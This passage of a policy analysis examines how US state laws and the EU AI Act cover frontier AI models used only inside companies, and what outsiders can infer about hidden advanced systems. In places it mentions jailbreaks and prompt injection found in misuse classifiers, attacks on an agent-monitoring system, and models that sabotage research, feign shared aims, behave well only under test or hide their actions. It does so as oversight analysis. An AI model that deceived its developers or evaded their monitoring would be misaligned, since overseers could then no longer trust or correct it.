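Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers most models in regular internal use. They rely on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo and on Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal coding assistant combines a model with tools and access to the company's files, so it would probably be such a system. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but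 Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial AI development should not qualify.

Maheshwari and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the Act only "arguably" addresses internal use because it does not state explicitly whether such use is covered. Recital 97 can also support the opposite view. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

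Kwon and Casper's reading seems plausible for a coding assistant that the whole company relies on, but less so for a model that a few researchers are testing. Location also matters because the Act concerns systems put into service in the EU, so use by staff in Dublin is more likely to count than use only in San Francisco.

AI companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including its ability to automate AI research, and protect against staff or models stealing the weights. They must give the AI Office a general framework describing their procedures and a detailed Model Report describing how they have used the model, including to develop other models.

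The detailed Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market, so Kwon and Casper conclude that officials would mainly get the general framework if a model stays internal. That conclusion seems to conflict with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the Model Report should be due as well.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
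|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger for a detailed report on a model | Giving it to a third party for use | Same | Same | Placing it on the EU market |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, for the framework and risk summaries | Yes, for the same duties and registration | Yes, for the same duties, registration and audits | Disputed |
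| Report on internal use | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | Same | Same | General framework; a Model Report if the model counts as on the market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency | AI Office |
| Timing | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Quarterly, or another schedule the office accepts | Quarterly, or another schedule the agency accepts | Model Report when the model reaches the market |
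| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public sees if the model stays internal | The framework; yearly anonymised incident figures | The framework; yearly incident figures from 2028; names of registered companies | The framework and a redacted audit from 2028; yearly incident figures from 2029 | Summaries of the framework or Model Report where needed to assess or reduce risk |

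The Illinois dates and incident deadline in the table come from the engrossed bill, except for the audit date, which Clark Hill gives for the law as enacted.

### One model, seen from three places

Suppose a company with staff in California, New York and Ireland starts using a powerful new model internally on 1 February 2027. It retires the model on 31 May without releasing it, and no reportable incident occurs.

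If the company reports at the end of each quarter, a California official receives the first summary on 31 March, 58 days after internal use began. The next arrives on 30 June, a month after the company stopped using the model. SB 53 does not require the summary to include the model's name, its test scores or the date when staff started using it. The official might read that the company considers its internal models low-risk, but not learn that one of them is new.

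How much an EU official would learn depends on whether internal use in Ireland counts as placing the model on the market, which is disputed. If it does, a company that has signed the Code owes a Model Report around 1 February, and the official would learn far more than the one in California, two months sooner. If it does not, the official may have only the company's general framework. The AI Act also requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission could then learn of the model during training, but it is similarly unclear whether this rule applies to a model that never reaches the market.

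The public would learn nothing about the model from these laws. The company's framework would be on its website, but it would describe procedures and might not have been updated for months. The public would learn about the model only from a leak, a voluntary announcement or someone outside the company who had been harmed by it.

Now suppose that on 10 March the company discovers a critical safety incident that poses no imminent danger to life. It must report the incident to New York by 13 March and to California by 25 March. If the EU rules apply, its deadline for reporting to the AI Office falls between 12 and 25 March, depending on the severity. The newspaper reader could see the incident in California's annual statistics in January 2028, but they would not name the company.

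If the company released the model on 1 June, it would have to publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments. But the law does not require it to disclose the date of first internal use, so readers couldn't calculate the release lag unless the company volunteered that date, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why the laws leave gaps

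In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three weaknesses in AI laws and proposals, including unclear scope. California and New York require a company's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company depends on its work. The ambiguity mainly affects when the company should review its safeguards, because the duty to send quarterly summaries does not depend on that word.

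Another weakness of the laws is that companies assess models at fixed times, although internal models keep changing. A company can assess a model in January, train it further on the company's own code in February and connect it to other systems in March. Each change may be minor, but together they can make the model much more capable. Customers usually want a stable version, which gives outsiders something to test, but internal users can move to a new version every day. The EU Code requires an update when a change materially undermines the earlier safety argument, but the company decides whether it does.

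The last weakness is that officials know only what the company tells them. California and New York ask for summaries, not the underlying test data, and give officials no independent way to check those summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Illinois's audit requirement, passed after their paper, should narrow this gap from 2028.

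Stronger powers for regulators may not be enough. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first need to know which company to ask, and the bill's main penalty applies to releasing a model without complying. A company that never released its model could break the law for years before anyone noticed.

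Kwon and Casper discuss basing duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or tasks that need access to sensitive systems. That would target the danger well, but officials would still depend on the company's description. A threshold based on how much computing power the company uses to run the model would be easier to measure, but it could miss a dangerous model that needs little computing power or cover a harmless one that runs all day.

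### Proposals for more useful reports

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a standard risk report that would satisfy the laws in California, New York and the EU. A developer would report on any internal system riskier than any it had released, whether because the system was more capable, had fewer safeguards or came from a new kind of training that made its goals harder to check. If the new system seriously undermined the previous safety argument, a full update would be due within 14 days. Quarterly reports would cover the combined effect of smaller changes.

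In the example above, officials would hear about the model by 15 February instead of 31 March. Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos Preview by 10 March, four weeks before it published the system card.

The report would consider both a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each danger, the developer would discuss means, motive and opportunity. For example, a company could argue that its model will not sabotage research because it lacks the skill, shows no tendency to do so, or works under monitoring that would catch it. Maheshwari and colleagues expect the argument from lack of skill to weaken as models improve. They think evidence about a model's motives will eventually matter most, although motives are hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to share their developer's aims.

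Some of the evidence they request would also help outsiders judge how close a system was to AGI. It includes the share of real software tasks the model can complete in the company's own code, and how much the company spends on running models for research compared with researchers' salaries. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose either figure, though a steep rise in either could show that AI was taking over skilled work before customers had access to the model.

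Charnock and colleagues propose questions about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would start with four that they think are especially useful and cost companies little:

- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
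- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it finds some?

Answering the question about abilities would directly reveal the gap between a developer's internal and public models. Even a broad answer, such as that hacking ability had jumped sharply, would be more informative than a statement that the risk remained low.

Both papers recommend regular reports as well as updates after important changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report at least every 90 days, published separately from system cards, because a system card covers one model and may omit other internal work. They also want companies to report new uses in sensitive work even if the previous safety argument still holds. This would create more paperwork than Maheshwari and colleagues' approach but give officials a better record of how much AI research the models were doing.

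The papers also differ on comparisons with other models. Maheshwari and colleagues would let a developer argue that an internal model adds little risk beyond what public AI systems already create. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers could justify their own governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is weaker. The first argument is reasonable if the same danger exists elsewhere, but it would let acceptable risk rise as public models became more dangerous.

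### What disclosure could cost

Public reports can help competitors. If a company reveals how an internal model relates to its public ones, rivals may learn of a new training run long before release. If it reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals may do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying some details, publishing broad figures, and giving exact figures only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

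Attackers could also learn from the reports. A description of how a company monitors its staff might help a dishonest employee, so Maheshwari and colleagues would put that material in a confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read a public report. But withholding details of the safeguards from everyone would also be risky, because independent testers need them to find weaknesses.

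Requiring a company to publish every embarrassing finding can also discourage it from looking for problems. Confidential review reduces that risk but leaves the public with less evidence. Some tests are also expensive to run and may provide little information about the strongest models, which already score near the maximum.

Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that others can check later. This seems too optimistic because, as they acknowledge, reports are hard to confirm without access to the internal models and the systems around them. A written record deters false statements only if contrary evidence is likely to come out, and a model that never leaves the company may produce none. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the prohibition can be enforced only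 if someone discovers them.

Confidential reports to regulators would answer many of their questions while avoiding most of the harm that disclosure can do to competition and security. That harm is therefore a stronger argument against publishing everything than against telling officials more.

### Access that companies have granted voluntarily

Some outsiders have had much better access than the laws require. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's non-public misuse classifiers and found weaknesses including universal jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But this access covered safeguards, and does not mean the institutes could examine everything the internal models were doing.

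David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator told only that Anthropic monitored its agents would not have known about them. For an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR received existing internal documents and asked the company written and spoken questions.

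In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe the resulting study as the first to compare the risks of internal deployment across companies. This access let METR check some claims itself instead of relying on company summaries. But the companies took part voluntarily, and no law required them to give METR access to the next generation of models.

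Evaluators embedded in a company could provide a more continuous view. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But Zvi Mowshowitz noted that they have so far had less access than employees.

Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with four outside organisations, an evaluator could notice a new model months before customers do and see changes that a quarterly summary might omit. The public may not hear about either, depending on what the evaluator is allowed to publish. Unlike a California official, an evaluator cannot seek a fine if the company gives a misleading answer.

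## What the cases share, and what outsiders can infer from them

The delays in this table start at different stages of a model's life, so the length column gives the starting point for each.

| Case | Who decided | Constraint | Length in days | What ended it | Who kept access | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Fear of misuse | 264, from announcement to full weights | Little sign of misuse; larger models elsewhere | OpenAI, four research partners | Smaller versions, a paper, the reasons |
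| GPT-4, 2022–23 | OpenAI | Safety work | 195 to 225, from end of training | OpenAI judged it ready | OpenAI, testers, Microsoft | An unnamed model in Bing for the last five weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Cyber misuse, probably cost | 105, from internal use to Fable 5 | Safeguards on a newer model | Anthropic, selected organisations | A system card and outside tests from April |
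| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Export-control order | 19, from withdrawal | A new classifier, promises to the government | Anthropic's American staff; later its foreign staff | That the model was offline; later the order itself |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI, at officials' request | Government request | 13, from limited release | OpenAI opened general access | OpenAI, a few partners | The announcement and some test results |
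| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Possible Critical cyber ability | 27, from public warning | New safeguards | OpenAI, with some work paused | The warning, later the reasons |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | The model's own behaviour | 50, from shelving to GPT-6.2 Astra | A successor | OpenAI | A short statement |
| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Google, then the Irish regulator | Data protection | 114, from US launch | More information and control for users | Customers elsewhere | The product abroad |
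| Ernie Bot, 2023 | Baidu, China's regulator | Approval before launch | 168, from presentation | Approval | Invited users, some businesses | Recorded demonstrations |
| Meta AI in the EU, 2023–25 | Meta | Data protection | About 540, from US launch | Meta launched a reduced version | Customers elsewhere | The product abroad |
| Siri AI on EU iPhones, 2026 | Apple | Digital Markets Act | No end date | – | Customers elsewhere | The product abroad |
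| Anthropic's newest models, late 2026 | Anthropic | Weak misuse classifiers | No end date | – | Anthropic | The reason for the hold |

The delays to GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra lasted weeks, as did the wait for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. Six other delays lasted months, from 105 days for a Mythos-class model to about 18 months for Meta AI in Europe. The delays to Siri AI and Anthropic's newest models have no end date. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, and OpenAI gave no date for letting ordinary customers use GPT-6 Astra to write exploits.

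Delays aren't necessarily getting shorter, even though all four short ones happened in 2026. The count for GPT-4 starts when its training ended, while the count for GPT-6 Astra starts with a public warning about a model that OpenAI was already training in July. The longest delays of 2026 may also still be running. The table can't include models that developers withhold without telling anyone, which are the cases most relevant to a hidden AGI.

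### What makes a delay long

Delays are easier to end when everyone knows what would end them. Anthropic resumed selling Fable 5 after building a classifier against one known technique. Apple and the European Commission disagree about what the law requires of Siri AI, so neither can predict when it will launch. Anthropic will release its newest models when its misuse classifiers are good enough, but it has not published a test for deciding when they are. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants his proposed limits on development to specify "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

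Doubts about how a model behaves are harder to resolve than doubts about its users. A company can test a misuse filter by paying people to attack it. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it, so a good result may not be reassuring. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to get less reliable. These doubts don't always cause a long delay, since OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within about seven weeks. But a company might want much stronger evidence before it releases a system that could do most skilled work.

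Better safeguards also don't remove a company's commercial reasons for not releasing a system that is good at AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former staff of frontier AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what would happen to a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, for example that it would vary by company.

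Twelve of the interviewees mentioned the risk of helping competitors, and ten mentioned scarce computing power. A former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that ratio, a company with enough useful research for the model to do would gain more by using the computing itself than by selling it for less than ten times its cost.

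The sample was small and probably not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI, and asked participants to recommend others. People who take the idea seriously were therefore more likely to take part.

OpenAI's actions a year later fit the minority view better. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra, which met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, to customers in ChatGPT, in Codex and for use in their own software. According to the system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. A company can therefore sell a model that is useful for AI research while making it harder to copy. But OpenAI might act differently with a model that could do the research by itself.

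### Pressures to release

Ten of the interviewees cited the companies' need for money as a reason to expect public release. One of them, a start-up founder, thought people overestimated how much companies would keep secret, because developers have to show investors growing revenue and "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

Competition also makes a finished model lose value quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its best model, on 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published 75 days later, scores models on an index that combines several tests of ability. GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index. OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. If OpenAI had kept GPT-6 Astra internal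 for those 75 days, it could have launched a model that was already behind two competitors.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the website LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train on private test questions, so Epoch AI's figure may understate the gap, though the two analyses may also cover different periods.

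Withholding models could weaken this pressure. In *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck notes that developers probably trained open-weight models partly by distilling stronger ones. Without new public models to distil, open-weight developers might fall further behind, which would give a company that had stopped releasing its best models less reason to start again.

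Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November. According to Tech Trenches, the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. People who bought shares after that warning have less reason to complain about a delay, but they can still sell if it hurts profits. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

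Researchers disagreed more about what governments might do than about money. In seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants suggested that the government might stop a company from keeping such a powerful model to itself. One frontier-company researcher said, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them." The US government intervened twice in June 2026, but both times it limited outsiders' access and let the developer keep using the model, except that Anthropic's foreign staff could not.

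All these pressures would be weaker for a company with a large lead. Buck thinks OpenAI is probably no longer in a position to hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. But if AI was speeding up a company's research, the company might be confident enough in its lead to wait. The first developer with an AGI-level system could be in that situation, so the short delays of 2026 are not a good guide to what it would do.

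### How far ahead internal models are

Most published estimates of the internal-public gap are guesses. The America First Policy Institute puts it at two months and *Model access for third-parties* puts it at three to six, but neither gives data. Buck considered a slightly different question, and his median guess was that he would need to see 2.5 months into the future to learn as much as he would by joining a frontier AI company. The staff he asked mostly gave similar answers.

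That figure measures the value of inside information, including knowledge of safety methods and how a company makes decisions, not the age of the best hidden model. Buck thinks employees now learn about new abilities only slightly before outsiders, because companies usually release models soon after testing them. All these guesses fall between two and six months, but the people making them may have heard the same rumours, so their agreement is weak evidence.

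Some past delays were longer, including GPT-4's. Buck counts a ten-month delay for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because a project known as Q* existed by November 2023 and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. But Q* may have been an early version of the method, in which case OpenAI had the finished model for less than ten months.

The best direct measurement comes from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, five days after the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported scores for how well its models predict text. The test text was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes one internal model (noted by Raschka, 2026, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

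Raschka explains that the scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, so they can be below 1. A model with a score of *s* typically gives the correct token a probability of *e*^−*s*. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, which gives a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scores 0.91, which gives 40%. OpenAI links a score of about 0.76, or 47%, to the model that began solving many long-standing mathematical problems.

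Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a further gap between Astra and the internal model. This confirms that OpenAI had a better base model than the one it had just released. The scores do not show how much better the internal model would be at a job, because the test measures only prediction. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable because of its later training. A small gap in scores could therefore accompany a large gap in ability.

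The measurement may be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects it distorts the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the scores correct for that. No other developer has published comparable figures, according to Hindustan Times, so nobody can use OpenAI's scores to estimate a gap for the whole industry.

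Charnock and colleagues warn that it may be especially hard to assess what the strongest unreleased models can do. Regulators need to know this to judge how much damage someone could do with stolen weights.

### How release delays bias public measures

Capability indexes and time-horizon charts mostly contain models that outsiders could test. METR, for example, waits until a model is public before adding its estimate to the chart, and Epoch AI's table gives each model's release date. If a company holds a finished model for six months, the model therefore doesn't affect the public trend until its release, when its abilities appear to be new.

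A constant delay moves the whole trend later without changing its slope. A changing delay is more misleading. Suppose the ability of the best internal models rises by *r* points a year, and the best public model is *L* years old. If *L* grows at a rate of *L*′ per year, the public score rises by only

*r*(1 − *L*′) points a year.

If *r* is 15 and the delay grows from two months to eight over one year, *L*′ is 0.5 and the public score rises by 7.5 points. Someone looking at the chart would conclude that the rate of progress had halved, although it hadn't changed inside the company. If the delay then shrinks back to two months over the next year, the public score rises by 22.5 points and progress seems to have sped up.

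Nobody could tell from the chart alone whether research or release had slowed down. If every developer published the date it first used each model internally, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, people who run capability indexes could plot each model by both that date and its release date.

Safeguards also bias outsiders' estimates of what a model can do. Outsiders test the version customers get, which may refuse some tasks or pass them to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does with high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology. A public score in those fields can accurately measure what customers can do with the model but understate what the developer's staff can do with it.

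### What forecasting questions count

The best-known AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require public access. Its full title asks when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a company could settle the question by announcing a system that it never sells. If the company kept the system secret, the question would stay open.

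Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a question from another forecasting site and gives the start of its rules. A single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to assemble a complicated model car with suitable robotic equipment, and do well on tests of academic knowledge and programming. A confident and credible statement from the developer can be enough, and the date that counts is when the system and its abilities are first described publicly. A companion question on "weakly general" AI has easier tests but also requires an announcement.

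The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and superforecasters, published in June 2026, defined AGI differently, as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters estimated the chance that most members of an expert panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100.

| | Metaculus | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
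| Ability required | A set of specific tests, including one with robotics | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Must the public know of it? | Yes | In practice, yes, since most panellists must agree |
| Must customers have access? | No | No, though panellists may want independent evidence |

The median dates from the two sources are estimates of different events, so they shouldn't be averaged. A system that could do any office job brilliantly but could not control a robot would meet the institute's definition and fail the Metaculus one, while a system that passed every Metaculus test might still be worse at legal work than most lawyers.

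The release lag adds little to the uncertainty of distant forecasts. In an older snapshot of the Metaculus question, with 1,421 forecasters, the middle half of the distribution ran from June 2027 to April 2042. A one-year delay is small compared with that range of almost 15 years, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether AGI will arrive within the next 18 months.

### A one-year delay, seen from July

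Suppose that on 1 January 2028 a large Californian developer finishes a system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Its staff start using it that day, but customers don't get it until 1 January 2029. In between, the company announces nothing and keeps selling weaker models.

| Measure | What it shows in July 2028 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index and METR's chart | The best released models, with no entry for the new system |
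| Metaculus question | Still open, because nobody has announced the system |
| Forecasting Research Institute's definition | Perhaps met since January, but panellists lack the evidence to agree |
| Sales and business surveys | The effects of the weaker models |
| OpenAI-style prediction scores | Possibly one unnamed internal model, if the company chooses to publish it |
| California's required reports | Two confidential summaries of catastrophic risk, perhaps without the system's name |
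| Embedded evaluators | Probably direct knowledge of the system, which they may not be free to publish |

The system could still affect the public indirectly. As Kwon and Casper argue, a company's internal use of AI influences what it later releases and when. The developer might use the system to train a cheaper model and put that model on sale in April. Epoch AI would record an improvement, but nobody outside the company would know how the developer achieved it.

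Results are the most likely clue that a company has an advanced system it hasn't released. A series of verified discoveries in unrelated fields would be better evidence of general ability than hundreds of proofs in mathematics. But the company would choose what to publish and when. According to Pachocki's account in the Free Press Journal, OpenAI's staff saw solutions to old problems arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Outsiders learn of such results only when the company or an employee discloses them.

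An incident could reveal the system against the developer's wishes, as the Hugging Face break-in did in 2026. A lack of incidents would mean little, because the developer might have good controls or the system might be good at hiding what it did.

Hiring is harder to interpret. If the company stopped recruiting junior researchers while its research sped up, AI might be doing their work, or the company might have run short of money. A company with a system this dangerous could even hire more people to secure and monitor it.

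A company's use of computing power may be more informative. If the company opened large new data centres but kept strict usage limits for customers, it was probably using much of the capacity itself. A listed company's quarterly accounts would also show whether research spending was growing much faster than the cost of serving customers. However, a large but ordinary training run could also produce both signs.

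Several weak signs together can be moderately strong evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that the company has such a system, or odds of 1 to 19. If she sees three independent signs, each twice as likely if the system exists, the odds become 8 to 19, or about 30%. But one new training run could cause high research spending, strict customer limits and a change in hiring. In that case she should treat them as little more than one sign, and her estimate should be close to 10%.

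The California summaries would not help her, because they are confidential.

Competition makes it less likely that a developer could keep a system secret for this long. If another US developer is four months behind, it will have a similar system by May 2028, and a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind could have one between July 2028 and January 2029. For the public to wait until 2029, each of these companies would also have to withhold its system, fall further behind, or face a legal restriction. Any of them could reveal what was possible by releasing or announcing its own system.

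If none of them did, the Metaculus question would resolve to a date in January 2029, when the public first read a description of the system, even though the developer's staff had already been using it for a year.
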